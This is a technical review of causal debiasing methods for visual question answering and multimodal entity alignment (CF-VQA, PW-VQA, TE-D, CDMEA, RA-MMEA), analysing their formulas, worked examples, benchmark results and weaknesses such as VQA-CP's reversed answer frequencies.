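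Full subtraction can also favour very unlikely answers. Suppose the question alone gives "tennis" a probability of one in a million as the colour of a banana, and noise in the full model raises that to one in 100,000. Its score after full subtraction is log 10, or about 2.3. In the example above, a picture that looks green raises the probability of "green" from 10% to 31%, for a score of 1.1, so "tennis" ranks above "green". This happens because full subtraction on log-probabilities removes the useful context in "what colour" together with the bias towards yellow. The assumption of equal frequencies makes sense only among answers that fit the question.

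## Subtracting the question effect in visual question answering

Full subtraction can remove useful context along with the bias. Niu and colleagues designed CF-VQA (2021) to keep that context. It combines the scores in a nonlinear formula before subtracting, and it learns a constant that controls how much the subtraction removes. They applied it to networks that are now long out of date, which represent a photograph as 36 detected regions and choose from a fixed list of answers. The formulas don't depend on those networks and are short enough to work through by hand.

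### Branches used only in training

CF-VQA builds on two methods from 2019 that train a question-only branch and then discard it. In one of them, RUBi, the branch produces a multiplier that scales each answer's score during training.

Cadene and colleagues illustrate the effect with a question about the colour of a banana. When the picture shows a yellow banana, the branch gives "yellow" a multiplier of 0.8 and the other colours smaller ones. The probability of "yellow" rises from 0.80 to 0.94, and the loss falls from 0.22 to 0.06, so the main model learns little from an example that the question alone could answer. When the banana is green, the same multipliers favour the wrong answer. The loss rises from 0.69 to 1.20, which pushes the main model to rely more on the picture.

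A second loss trains the branch to predict the answer by itself. The branch and the main model share a question encoder, so Cadene and colleagues stop this loss from changing the encoder, which might otherwise learn the bias directly.

The other method, Learned-Mixin, by Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer, computes a separate weight for the question branch on each example. Niu and colleagues write its training score as

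log σ(z_k) + g(k)·log σ(z_q)

where z_k and z_q are the scores of the fused and question branches, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), and g(k) is a weight computed from the fused representation. At test time only z_k remains. The weight leaves a loophole, because training can drive g(k) towards zero, and the fused branch then learns the bias as it would in ordinary training. A variant counters this with a penalty on the entropy of the question term. On UpDn, a network that weighs the detected regions of a picture according to the question, the penalty raised accuracy under changed answer frequencies from 48.78% to 52.01%. It also lowered accuracy on the ordinary VQA v2 data from 63.26% to 56.35%.

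Niu and colleagues object that both methods discard the question branch's information about which answers are sensible. For one photograph with the question "Is this food hot or cold?", RUBi gave "no" a probability of 29.5% and "hot" 11.6%. When they kept RUBi's question branch and ranked answers by the total indirect effect (TIE), "hot" got 99.4%.

### Three branches and one constant

CF-VQA has a question branch with score z_q, an image branch with score z_v and a fused branch with score z_k. A formula h combines the three scores for each answer. Niu and colleagues tested two versions:

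SUM: h = log σ(z_q + z_v + z_k)

Harmonic: h = log [P / (1 + P)], where P = σ(z_q)·σ(z_v)·σ(z_k)

In SUM, a strong score from one branch can make up for a weak score from another. In Harmonic, one small factor makes P small, so an answer needs some support from all three branches to score well. Training minimises the sum of the cross-entropy losses for h, z_q and z_v.

To compute the question's direct effect, the method needs scores for the two branches it blocks. Niu and colleagues use the same number c for every answer, which amounts to a uniform guess. The model then ranks answers by

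TIE = h(z_q, z_v, z_k) − h(z_q, c, c)

It subtracts no separate effect of the image, so any bias in the image branch stays in the score.

The constant c determines how sharply the subtracted scores distinguish between answers. Niu and colleagues learn it with an extra loss,

L_kl = −(1/|A|) Σ p(a)·log p\*(a)

where |A| is the number of candidate answers, p is the softmax of the full scores and p\* is the softmax of the question-only scores h(z_q, c, c). They call this a Kullback–Leibler divergence. Strictly it is a cross-entropy, but the two differ only by an amount that c doesn't affect. The loss changes c and nothing else, and it is smallest when the two distributions are as similar as c can make them.

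In SUM, the subtracted score is log σ(z_q + 2c). If c is very large, this score is close to zero for every answer, and subtracting it has no effect. As c becomes very negative, the score approaches z_q + 2c. Since 2c is the same for every answer but z_q is not, the subtraction then removes the question score in full. The question branch's own loss makes z_q an estimate of log p(y|q) plus a constant, so this limit is the full subtraction of log-probabilities derived earlier. In *Supplementary Materials for "Counterfactual VQA"*, Niu and colleagues state that a very negative c also leaves the bias in place because the subtracted score becomes the same for every answer, but this is wrong, at least in exact arithmetic.

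The constant therefore acts much like a control on how much of the question effect is subtracted, from none to all of it. But the loss used to learn it uses only training data, which contain no information about how far the answer frequencies will shift.

### What the formulas reward

This example uses invented scores to illustrate how SUM works when c = 0. The question is about the colour of bananas, and the picture shows green ones. "Image evidence" means z_v + z_k, although the fused branch also receives the question.

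| Answer | Question score | Image evidence | Full score | Question-only score | TIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | 3 | 1 | −0.02 | −0.05 | 0.03 |
| Green | −1 | 3.5 | −0.08 | −1.31 | 1.23 |
| Red | −4 | 0.5 | −3.53 | −4.02 | 0.49 |

The full score ranks "yellow" narrowly first, and subtracting the question effect corrects the answer to "green". But the subtraction also ranks "red" above "yellow", although "red" has half as much image evidence.

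This happens because log σ is nearly flat for large positive numbers and has a slope of nearly 1 for large negative ones. The same image evidence therefore adds almost nothing to the score of an answer that the question already favours, but counts almost in full for one that the question makes unlikely. With c = 0, "yellow" can never score more than 0.049. Even if the bananas were plainly yellow, with image evidence of 10, "red" would still score higher with image evidence of 0.05.

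A larger c changes the outcome, because an answer's TIE is positive only if its image evidence exceeds 2c. With c = 1, "green" gets 0.23, "yellow" −0.01 and "red" −1.40, so the weak evidence for "red" now counts heavily against it. When c exceeds about 1.9, the subtraction is too weak and "yellow" scores highest again, yet the same c has to suit every question and answer.

Harmonic treats unlikely answers more evenly. Its TIE equals

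log [σ(z_v)·σ(z_k) / σ(c)²]

minus a correction whose size is always below 0.69, so the question score nearly cancels. To apply it to the bananas, suppose the image evidence splits into 0.5 and 0.5 for "yellow", 1 and 2.5 for "green", and 0.25 and 0.25 for "red". With c = 0, the three answers get 0.34, 0.89 and 0.23. "Green" wins, and "red" is last.

### Results when answer frequencies change

The main test is VQA-CP v2, which re-divides VQA v2 so that an answer common for a question type in training is usually rare for that type in the test set. It has 65 question types, with about 438,000 training questions and 220,000 test questions. Most words in the test questions also occur in training.

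The table gives results for S-MRL, the network that Cadene and colleagues used as their baseline. "Other" covers every question whose answer is not yes, no or a number.

| Accuracy (%) | VQA-CP v2, all | Yes/no | Number | Other | VQA v2, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-MRL alone | 38.46 | 42.85 | 12.81 | 43.20 | 63.10 |
| RUBi | 47.11 | 68.65 | 20.28 | 43.18 | 61.16 |
| RUBi, ranked by TIE | 54.69 | 89.90 | 32.39 | 42.01 | 60.53 |
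| SUM in training, fused branch alone in testing | 48.27 | 74.60 | 20.96 | 41.96 | – |
| CF-VQA, Harmonic | 51.27 | 77.80 | 20.64 | 45.76 | 62.49 |
| CF-VQA, SUM | 55.05 | 90.61 | 21.50 | 45.61 | 60.94 |

CF-VQA with SUM scores 16.6 points higher than S-MRL alone. About 9.8 of those points come from training with the extra branches, since the network reaches 48.27% without subtraction. The subtraction adds the other 6.8. On VQA v2, accuracy falls by 2.2 points.

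Most of the gain comes from yes/no questions. The accuracies in the table imply that yes/no questions make up about 29% of the test, number questions 15% and other questions 56%. With these shares, yes/no questions account for 13.9 of the 16.6 points gained, and other questions for only 1.3.

Niu and colleagues argue that the TIE keeps useful context, such as the hint in "what colour". This context should help most on "other" questions, where the question rules out most of a long list of possible answers. The evidence is mixed. Ranking RUBi's answers by the TIE lowered accuracy on "other" questions from 43.18% to 42.01%. In CF-VQA, the subtraction raised accuracy by 0.3 to 3.7 points in all six combinations of three networks and two formulas. Whether CF-VQA beats an uncorrected network on these questions can depend on which baseline score is used. With UpDn, it scores 44.97%, above the 41.72%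 that Niu and colleagues got when they ran UpDn themselves but below the published 46.05%.

Context can also pull the model towards vague answers. When Niu and colleagues ranked RUBi's answers by the TIE, the model called some "round green things" vegetables, while RUBi alone had correctly said peas with 97.3% confidence. When asked why some people were wearing wetsuits, it ranked "safety" above "surfing". Niu and colleagues selected these failures themselves, so the examples don't show how common such errors are.

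The results depend heavily on the reference. When Niu and colleagues replaced the uniform guess with the answer frequencies of the training set, SUM scored 38.06%, slightly below S-MRL alone, while Harmonic fell less, to 46.29%. When they learned a separate constant for each answer, SUM scored 27.52%. They suggest that a uniform guess gives a "safe" estimate of the direct effect, but the main evidence for using it is the resulting score on the test set.

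### The case against VQA-CP

Before CF-VQA appeared, Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020) criticised three practices in research using VQA-CP in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*. First, many methods exploit the fact that answer frequencies in the test set are roughly the reverse of those in training. Second, many researchers choose settings by their score on the test set, because VQA-CP has no official validation set. Third, most measure ordinary accuracy on a second copy of the model, retrained on VQA v2. "Yes" and "no" are about equally common in VQA v2, so a method that favours rare training answers has little imbalance to reverse there, and the check misses the ordinary accuracy lost by the model trained on VQA-CP.

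To show how much reversal alone can achieve, Teney and colleagues built baselines that have no practical use. One ignores the picture and samples an answer from the reversed training frequencies for that type of question. Another runs UpDn and then forbids its top-ranked answer. A third, closer to the published methods, adds copies of the training questions with random pictures and penalises the network, with strength λ, for answering them correctly.

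They tested the same trained model on VQA-CP's test set and on 8,000 questions held out from its training set, where the answer frequencies match those in training. Niu and colleagues later followed this advice, and the table includes two of their results. The two groups may have held out different questions.

| Accuracy (%) | Held-out, all | Held-out, yes/no | Test, all | Test, yes/no | Test, other |
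|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw, reversed frequencies | 24.35 | 55.36 | 31.81 | 83.25 | 0.02 |
| UpDn | 64.73 | 79.45 | 38.82 | 42.98 | 43.95 |
| UpDn, top answer forbidden | 30.90 | 44.12 | 40.61 | 82.44 | 22.26 |
| UpDn, random pictures, λ = 5 | 59.28 | 70.66 | 51.15 | 75.06 | 45.99 |
| UpDn, random pictures, λ = 12 | 54.24 | 64.22 | 55.37 | 83.89 | 44.20 |
| CF-VQA, Harmonic, on UpDn | 65.47 | 79.09 | 49.74 | 74.81 | 45.19 |
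| CF-VQA, SUM, on S-MRL | 57.86 | 66.24 | 55.05 | 90.61 | 45.61 |

On yes/no questions, the random draw beat every previously published method in Teney and colleagues' comparison. On number questions, it scored 49.30%, against 31.12% for the best of those methods. Forbidding the top answer nearly doubled UpDn's accuracy on yes/no questions, because the model's second choice is usually the opposite answer. But it halved accuracy on the held-out questions and on questions in the "other" category.

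The criticism by Teney and colleagues fits the SUM version of CF-VQA well, though they did not test the method. Its accuracy on yes/no questions is 24 points higher when the answer frequencies differ from those in training than when they are similar. Better use of the picture should help in both cases, so the difference suggests that the model favours answers that were rare in training. The formula can cause this because it gives more weight to image evidence for answers that the question makes unlikely.

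A score of 90.61% doesn't prove that the model used the picture either. The random draw sometimes picks the less likely answer, so always choosing the more likely one would do better. If a draw between two answers follows the test frequencies and is right 83% of the time, the more likely answer is right up to about 91% of the time. Shuffling the pictures, as Gat and colleagues did with CSS, would show how much of SUM's score depends on them.

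The criticism applies much less to Harmonic. It scores about the same on yes/no questions in both settings, 79.09% and 74.81%, and its overall accuracy on the held-out questions is slightly above UpDn's. Compared with the random-picture penalty at λ = 5, it has nearly the same accuracy on yes/no questions in the test and is 8 points better on the held-out ones. SUM has higher yes/no accuracy than the penalty at λ = 12 in both settings, though on a different network. So CF-VQA does more than reverse frequencies, but the version with the highest test score is not the one with the best evidence of using the picture.

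Niu and colleagues set aside methods that add training examples, including some that scored higher than CF-VQA, because the added examples change the training frequencies and so avoid the problem that VQA-CP poses. CF-VQA leaves the training data biased. But by Teney and colleagues' standard, it still takes advantage of how the test was built, because it aims to reduce the answer's general dependence on the question.

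Some such assumption is unavoidable because, as the earlier derivation showed, the right amount to subtract depends on the frequencies in the new data, which a developer normally doesn't know. On a benchmark with one extreme shift, a method can score well by making one particular guess about those frequencies. Teney and colleagues recommend concentrating on other questions, which are much harder to get right by chance, and designing future benchmarks with several kinds and degrees of shift. Some later work uses a wider range of tests. For example, *Debiasing Visual Question Answering via Ensemble Gradient Detection and Iterative Attention Forgetting* reports results on GQA-OOD, VQA-VS and VQA-CE as well as on VQA-CP v2 and VQA v2.

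### Removing image bias as well

CF-VQA subtracts only the question's effect, so the image can still lead it to an answer that makes no sense. In one example, the picture shows a woman and a cat, the question is "Is she eating?", and CF-VQA answers "cat" with high confidence. *Unveiling Cross Modality Bias in Visual Question Answering* (Vosoughi, Deng and colleagues, 2023) uses this case to motivate possible-worlds VQA (PW-VQA), which is meant to reduce bias from both the question and the image. PW-VQA correctly answers "no" in this example.

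They trace both biases to the people who wrote the dataset, whose experience influences which questions they ask about a picture and which answers they give. The causal graph represents this experience as a hidden common cause of question and answer. It also treats the question and the image as competing explanations of the model's answer. Once one of them seems to explain the answer, the model is less likely to use the other.

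In practice, they keep CF-VQA's three branches and change the fusion formula. Writing a, b and d for σ(z_q), σ(z_v) and σ(z_k), the new formula simplifies to

h = [1/(α + 1)]·log [(abd)^α·(ab + bd + ad)]

where α is a setting they fix at 1.5.

The paper is less clear about what the method subtracts. One equation blocks only the fused branch and keeps the real scores of both the question and the image, so it would remove both direct effects. The equation given for choosing answers also blocks the image branch, as in CF-VQA, so it removes only the question's effect. If the method used the second equation, any reduction in image bias must come from the new fusion formula.

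With S-MRL, PW-VQA scores 60.26% on VQA-CP v2, compared with 55.05% for CF-VQA. Number questions account for all of the net gain, with accuracy rising from 21.50% for CF-VQA to 59.13% for PW-VQA. Accuracy falls from 90.61% to 88.09% on yes/no questions and changes little on other questions, from 45.61% to 45.99%.

That pattern may not reflect better counting, because the random draw with reversed frequencies already got 49.30% on number questions. When Vosoughi and colleagues retrained the model on VQA v2, it got only 43.17% of number questions right, slightly less than CF-VQA. The number questions in the VQA-CP test may be easier, but better counting should have improved the VQA v2 score too. Vosoughi and colleagues also tried 11 values of α and mention "validation on the test split", which suggests that they chose α by its test score. Teney and colleagues recommend scoring the same trained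 model on held-out data, which would help to distinguish better counting from a reversal of answer frequencies.

### Smaller pieces of the question, and hidden causes

Other researchers have kept the subtraction but changed what they count as the bias. *Eliminating the Language Bias for Visual Question Answering with fine-grained Causal Intervention* (2024) divides the question's effect into the effects of keywords and of sentence structure. The method masks certain keywords or the structure to create altered questions, trains a branch on them, and subtracts both effects word by word. This could in principle separate the effect of "bananas" from that of "what colour", which CF-VQA's single question score can't do.

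Patil, Maharana and Bansal (2023), in *Debiasing Multimodal Models via Causal Information Minimization*, drop the direct path from question to answer. They point out that some biases depend on both the image and the question. For instance, a model trained mostly on questions about the central object in a picture may report that object's colour when asked about a partly hidden one. A question-only branch can't capture such a bias. They therefore assume a *confounder*, a hidden variable that affects both the fused representation and the answer, and try to estimate it from the representation.

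Their estimate relies on the idea that shortcuts are the simplest features that predict the answer. The stronger of their two methods, TE-D, squeezes the biased model's representation into a shorter list of numbers and trains this list to predict the answer. At the same time it minimises

R(Z, ε) = ½·log₂ det(I + (d/(nε²))·ZZᵀ)

where Z holds n of the compressed lists, each with d numbers, I is the identity matrix and ε is the allowed error. R estimates how many bits it takes to store a list to that precision, and it is large when the lists vary in many directions. Minimising it discards complex information, and the prediction loss keeps whatever simple information is most useful for answering. TE-D treats the result as the confounder and subtracts it from the original representation. Unlike CF-VQA, it subtracts before the classifier produces any scores. An additional loss pushes the corrected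 representation away from the estimated confounder.

Their other method, ATE-D, compresses the representations with an autoencoder and clusters the results. It then weights each feature by 1 minus its average similarity to the clusters, so features that resemble the common patterns count for less.

There is evidence that the compression finds real biases. A classifier that used only TE-D's estimated confounder got 28% right on the VQA-CP test, while the whole model got about 44%. The classifier's most frequent answers matched those of the training set. These made up 0.34% of the possible answers but covered about 67% of the training questions. ATE-D gives less weight to features that resemble the confounders, and giving them more weight instead significantly reduced accuracy when the answer frequencies changed.

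TE-D's gains are small but more evenly spread than CF-VQA's. With the LXMERT network, TE-D raised accuracy on VQA-CP from 41.2% to 43.4%, gaining 4.2 points on yes/no questions and 1.6 on other questions. It also helped on GQA-OOD, which tests questions with common and rare answers separately. Overall accuracy on GQA-OOD rose from 54.6% to 56.8%, and accuracy on rare answers rose from 49.8% to 51.4%, while accuracy on the ordinary GQA test stayed about the same. Accuracy improved for both common and rare answers, so reversed answer frequencies are unlikely to explain the improvement.

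Two other methods, D-VQA and GenB, did much better on VQA-CP with the same network, reaching 52.4% and 52.8%. Patil and colleagues acknowledge that methods that add or rebalance training examples also work better than theirs. When they added TE-D to a reduced version of D-VQA, which targets the biases of single modalities, accuracy rose from 43.9% to 44.6%. They take this as a sign that some bias comes from the combination of the two inputs.

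The central assumption is also questionable, because a simple feature can be stable. The compression step could remove the reliable link between "what colour" and the names of colours, because nothing in the step distinguishes it from the unreliable link between "bananas" and "yellow".

The standard version of LXMERT was pretrained on VQA v2. VQA-CP only re-divides those questions, so that version has already seen many test questions with their answers. Patil and colleagues therefore trained the network from scratch, and they warn that their scores are not comparable with earlier ones that benefited from the leak. Any newer model trained on VQA v2 has the same advantage, which makes VQA-CP a poor test for it.

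## Subtracting the image effect in entity alignment

In CF-VQA, the subtraction affects different answers differently because the fusion formula is nonlinear. Su and colleagues apply the same causal definitions to entity alignment, where they suspect that images dominate, but they combine the scores in a weighted sum. This makes their method, CDMEA, easier to analyse and the subtraction simpler than the causal terms suggest.

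### Three scores for every pair

CDMEA gives each pair of entities three similarity scores. The image score, Y_v, is based only on the two entities' images, which a pretrained network (VGG-16 or ResNet-152) turns into lists of numbers.

The graph score, Y_g, comes from an encoder that starts with an entity's attributes and adds information from its neighbours. Before adding a neighbour, the encoder multiplies the neighbour's representation by the matrix

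W_r = I − 2·h_r·h_rᵀ

where I is the identity matrix and h_r is a learned vector of length 1 for the type of relation. This is a mirror reflection. Each relation type changes the direction of the neighbour's vector in its own way, but none can change its length. A separate attention weight, which also depends on the relation type, sets how much the neighbour counts. The encoder has two such layers, and the final representation places the starting features and the output of each layer one after the other.

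The fused score, Y_m, comes from a second encoder of the same kind that starts with image features instead of attributes. An entity's fused representation therefore contains features of its own image and its neighbours' images.

All three scores are dot products. The model combines them as

Y = w_v·Y_v + w_g·Y_g + w_m·Y_m

The weights are positive and add up to 1. A softmax computes them from three learned numbers, φ_v, φ_g and φ_m, which are the same for every pair of entities.

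Training minimises the sum of four contrastive losses, one for each score and one for their combination. Each loss is lower when the model scores a seed pair above mismatched pairs. The loss on Y_v trains the image branch to match entities by itself, as CF-VQA trains its question branch to answer alone.

### A subtraction that lowers one weight

For the reference condition, Su and colleagues set the score of any absent input to zero. With only the images present, the combined score is w_v·Y_v, and this is the direct effect of the images. The model ranks candidates by the full score minus β times that effect. Written out, this is

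Y − β·w_v·Y_v = (1 − β)·w_v·Y_v + w_g·Y_g + w_m·Y_m

The subtraction multiplies the image branch's weight by 1 − β and changes nothing else. At the best reported setting, β = 0.2, it cuts that weight by 20%. If the three weights were equal, the image branch's share would fall from 33.3% to 28.6%. Lowering φ_v by 0.22 would give the same ranking without any causal analysis, because log 0.8 is about −0.22.

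Two problems from visual question answering don't arise when the branches are combined in a linear sum. The reference value doesn't matter as long as it is the same for every candidate, because adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the ranking. And because the branches don't interact, the total indirect effect equals the natural indirect effect, so there is no need to choose between the two.

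Subtracting the image effect lowers scores more for candidates with similar images, so it can correct a ranking. The table shows the subtraction for the two invented examples from the discussion of dissimilar data, with weights of 0.6 for images and 0.4 for the graph, and without a fused branch.

| β | True match, images differ | False match | True match, facts differ | False match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
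| 0 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| 1/3 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.41 |

When the images differ, the true match moves ahead only if β exceeds 1/3, so the setting that worked best for CDMEA would not correct this error. At β = 0.2, the subtraction helps in this first example only if the original image weight was between 0.50 and 0.56. When the facts differ, the true match falls behind once β exceeds 4/9. A value between 1/3 and 4/9 gets both examples right, but other pairs would need other values, and CDMEA uses the same β for all pairs.

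The subtraction also leaves images in the fused branch. The encoder uses the entity's own image features as the first part of the fused representation. The dot product of two fused representations is the sum of the dot products of their parts, so Y_m includes a direct comparison of the two images that β doesn't affect. Even β = 1 would not stop the model from matching images. An experiment that removed whole branches suggests that this second route is important. With 20% of the pairs as seeds, removing the image branch had a relatively minor effect, while removing the fused branch or the graph branch caused a large drop in performance. Su and colleagues give the same explanation, that the fused branch already uses the images.

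### What the causal account adds

If CDMEA's subtraction is a change of weight, the causal account needs another justification. It does give a reason to reduce the image branch rather than another, and to train that branch with its own loss, but it doesn't determine the size of the reduction. By definition, the total indirect effect requires β = 1, but when Su and colleagues tried values from 0.0 to 0.9, accuracy peaked at 0.2. Removing the whole direct effect of the images should have worked best if all of it were bias, so the peak at 0.2 suggests that most of what the image branch contributes is useful.

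A more ordinary explanation is that training stops before the weights settle. CDMEA uses the AdamW optimiser with a learning rate of 0.0005, and AdamW moves a parameter by roughly the learning rate or less at each update. With 20% seeds, the model trains for roughly 600 updates before it adds pairs of its own. If the three φ values use the same settings as the rest of the network, each can move by only about 0.3 in that time. The subtraction is equivalent to a further move of 0.22.

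If this explanation is right, the subtraction should help most when training has been short, and at β = 0.2 the improvement was indeed largest in the first 150 epochs (passes through the training data). Su and colleagues conclude that debiased inference speeds up convergence. But the same pattern would appear if the image branch is ahead early on because it starts from a pretrained network, and the learned weights adjust slowly as the other branches catch up. Giving the three φ values a higher learning rate would be a simple way to distinguish between the two explanations.

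The way the researchers chose β is a smaller concern. They selected their settings by a grid search on Hits@1 and mention no validation set. If they used the test pairs, the reported gain is slightly too high. The excess can't be large, because β is a single number with few candidate values, and with about 10,000 test pairs the random error in Hits@1 is only about half a point. Using the method on new graphs is a harder problem, because β = 0.2 reflects the images and facts in these datasets.

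### How much of the improvement comes from the subtraction

The main results use 20% of the known pairs for training:

| Hits@1 (%) | FB15K-DB15K | FB15K-YAGO15K |
|---|---|---|
| Best earlier method in the comparison | 63.1 | 53.0 |
| CDMEA without the subtraction | 63.8 | 59.9 |
| CDMEA | 67.4 | 62.3 |
| Graph effect subtracted instead | 55.1 | 52.8 |
| No loss on the combined score | 56.5 | 53.7 |
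| No separate losses on the three branches | 64.4 | 59.0 |
| Contrastive loss from earlier methods | 64.3 | 58.1 |

On FB15K-DB15K, CDMEA beats the best earlier method, IBMEA (by the same research group), by 4.3 points, and the subtraction accounts for 3.6 of them. On FB15K-YAGO15K, CDMEA beats the best earlier method, SimDiff, by 9.3 points, but the subtraction accounts for only 2.4 of them. The rest comes from the encoders and the training losses, and the choice of contrastive loss made a larger difference there than the subtraction did.

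The subtraction raised Hits@10, the share of true matches ranked in the top ten, by only 1.9 and 0.4 points. It therefore mostly reorders candidates that were already near the top, as expected from a small change of weight. The gain may also build up during training. CDMEA adds confident predictions to its training pairs, and if it chooses them using the corrected scores, each round would start from slightly better data.

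Subtracting the graph effect instead of the image effect lowered Hits@1 well below its level with no subtraction. Su and colleagues take this to mean that the graph has little bias to remove. In terms of weights, the model does worse with less weight on the graph and better with less weight on the image. That would also happen if neither input contained shortcuts and the graph had too little weight for how informative it is.

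CDMEA's lead over other methods depends on who ran them. On FB15K-DB15K, PCMEA, a 2024 method, scored 59.6% when Su and colleagues ran it. A later paper, discussed below, lists it at 67.6%, slightly above CDMEA. On FB15K-YAGO15K, PCMEA scored 51.8% in Su and colleagues' run and 59.0% in the later paper, both below CDMEA's 62.3%.

The paper's nine benchmarks are these two datasets at three seed sizes each and three bilingual datasets, which match Chinese, Japanese and French entries with English ones. On the bilingual datasets, CDMEA beats the next-best method by 0.6 to 1.1 points. CDMEA can also be roughly compared there with ALMEA, the method that replaces missing inputs with estimates, because SimDiff has almost the same scores in both papers. CDMEA gets 86.5%, 86.3% and 87.7%, against 83.7%, 84.5% and 86.9% for ALMEA in the table by Zhang and colleagues.

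### Adding the subtraction to other models

A stronger test is to add only the subtraction to an existing model. Su and colleagues did this with three models. The table gives each model's gain in Hits@1 and, in brackets, the share of its errors that the subtraction removed.

| Gain in points (share of errors removed) | 20% seeds | 50% seeds | 80% seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCLEA, FB15K-DB15K | 1.6 (3%) | 1.6 (4%) | 0.9 (4%) |
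| DESAlign, FB15K-DB15K | 4.6 (10%) | 3.5 (12%) | 0.3 (2%) |
| MEAformer, FB15K-DB15K | 7.9 (18%) | 6.0 (20%) | 4.3 (21%) |
| MCLEA, FB15K-YAGO15K | 2.5 (4%) | 1.0 (2%) | 1.6 (5%) |
| DESAlign, FB15K-YAGO15K | 6.9 (13%) | 4.6 (12%) | 1.2 (4%) |
| MEAformer, FB15K-YAGO15K | 10.8 (20%) | 6.4 (16%) | 2.4 (8%) |

All 18 gains are positive, which is the best evidence in the paper that these models give images too much weight. Most are also too large to be chance. Su and colleagues report no standard deviations, but when Zhang and colleagues ran MCLEA and MEAformer five times with 20% seeds, Hits@1 varied by only 0.1 to 0.2 points. Those runs apparently trained on the original seeds alone, so the variation may be greater when models add their own pairs.

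MEAformer gained the most from the subtraction. Su and colleagues attribute this to its cross-modal fusion during training, which they consider close to the structure that the subtraction assumes. With 80% of the pairs as seeds, MEAformer with the subtraction reached 83.7% on FB15K-DB15K, just above CDMEA's 83.5%.

The subtraction can make results worse for some pairs even when it improves the average. In the failed match for "Mayor", MEAformer already relied too much on the graph, so giving the image less weight would worsen that imbalance.

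The table doesn't settle whether Su and colleagues are right that scarce training data makes the bias worse. All six gains in points are larger at 20% seeds than at 80%, but as a share of errors, only three are larger at 20%, and the other three are slightly larger at 80%.

### Noisy and dissimilar images

Su and colleagues designed CDMEA for pairs with misleading images. In the noise test, its scores stayed relatively high while the other models' scores fell. It also did best at every level of image similarity between the test pairs. With the image effect subtracted, it ranked the true match first for all four of the Chinese and English entries described earlier.

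Both tests compare CDMEA with models that have different encoders and losses, so they can't show how much of the robustness comes from the subtraction. A 20% cut leaves most of a corrupted image's influence in place. The fused branch could explain part of the robustness, since it combines an entity's image with its neighbours' images, which may dilute the damage to any one image. Running CDMEA with β = 0 on the same noisy images would measure how much the subtraction contributes.

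CDMEA handles missing images inconsistently. To compute the direct effect, it gives an absent input a score of zero, but when an entity really has no image, it uses a random filler, as earlier methods did. Using the zero score in both cases would remove the filler from the image branch. The fused branch would still need a substitute, because it starts from image features.

### Judging each image separately

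A single β applies equally to a clear portrait and a wrong picture. *Knowing When to Trust Images* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents RA-MMEA, a model that tries to decide for each image whether to use it. The model represents an entity's image, graph neighbours, relation types and attributes separately, compares the four representations with one another, and gives each a *dependency score*. The scores add up to 1, and a higher score is meant to show closer agreement with the other inputs.

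RA-MMEA treats the image's score w as the probability that the image is reliable, and draws yes with that probability and no otherwise. It draws with Gumbel-Softmax, which lets gradients pass through a discrete choice, so training can improve how the model makes that choice. If the draw is no, the model discards the image, and a variational autoencoder generates a substitute representation from the other three inputs. It does the same for entities without an image.

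With 20% of the FB15K-DB15K pairs as seeds and no added pairs, the full model scored 84.9%. It scored 79.8% with the reliability check alone, 70.1% with the substitutes alone and 68.2% with neither. Keeping the rejected images alongside their substitutes lowered the score by only 1.4 to 1.8 points.

To test whether the check finds bad images, Li and colleagues swapped the images of 20%, 50% or 80% of the entities. The model rejected 75.2%, 74.9% and 75.1% of the swapped images, respectively. They take these stable rates as evidence that the check works, but the model might reject about 75% of all images, right or wrong. The four scores add up to 1 and so average 0.25, which would produce that rejection rate if images score about the same as the other inputs. Taken literally, the paper's formula gives every input a score of exactly 0.25, though that may be a slip in the notation. The paper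 doesn't report how often the model rejects correct images, so we can't tell whether the check works better than discarding three quarters of the images at random.

Random discarding could explain some of the gain, since hiding inputs during training also helped ALMEA. Applying the check to relation types instead of images, without substitutes, gave 70.8%, and applying it to attributes gave 73.2%. Both are above the 68.2% without any check, although Li and colleagues had no particular reason to think relation types or attributes were unreliable.

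One result counts against this explanation. Replacing Gumbel-Softmax with ordinary random draws, which don't let the model learn from its decisions, lowered Hits@1 to 50.3%, so the learned decisions matter. The paper's examples are also sensible. The model rejected a nearly blank picture for "Compact disc" and a map of Europe for the European football championship, and accepted a portrait of Édouard Daladier. But these are selected cases, so it remains unclear whether the model can reliably tell good images from bad ones.

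### One strength or many judgements

RA-MMEA's main scores are far higher than CDMEA's, but the two models differ in much more than how they treat unreliable images. All results in the table use 20% of the pairs as seeds.

| | CDMEA | RA-MMEA |
|---|---|---|
| Image features | VGG-16 or ResNet-152 | CLIP |
| Attribute features | List of attributes present | The same kind of list, plus BERT text features |
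| Training | 200 epochs, with added pairs | 500 epochs, then optionally 500 more with added pairs |
| FB15K-DB15K, no image correction | 63.8% | 68.2% without added pairs |
| FB15K-DB15K, full model | 67.4% | 84.9% without added pairs, 91.5% with them |
| FB15K-YAGO15K, full model | 62.3% | 78.7% without added pairs, 89.9% with them |

CLIP is a network pretrained on images and their captions, and BERT is a pretrained language model. RA-MMEA without its two new components or any added pairs still scores higher than the full CDMEA. Better features could also shrink the problem that CDMEA addresses. For example, a network trained on captions may produce more similar features for a company's logo and its office building than VGG-16 does. Running CDMEA with CLIP features would test this, but *Learning with Dual-level Noisy Correspondence for Multi-modal Entity Alignment* (2025) reports that the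 raw data for both datasets are no longer available, so the test would need a surviving copy of the images.

The two corrections can be compared more closely on MEAformer, since both groups tested theirs on it using FB15K-DB15K with 20% seeds. Su and colleagues' subtraction raised it from 55.8% to 63.7%, with added pairs. Li and colleagues' two components raised it from 41.7% to 50.6%, apparently without added pairs. The subtraction removed about 18% of the errors, and the two components about 15%. Because the starting points differ, these results don't show which correction is better, but they give no sign that judging every image separately works better than a single cut in the images' weight. The subtraction also needs far less computation, since it reuses scores the model has already computed.

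The two methods also target different faults. RA-MMEA checks whether an image fits its own entity, while CDMEA addresses true matches whose images differ. An emblem and a view of the campus are both good pictures of Fudan University, so a perfect reliability check would accept both, but their low similarity would still count against the match. To correct this, a model would have to judge the two images together rather than separately.

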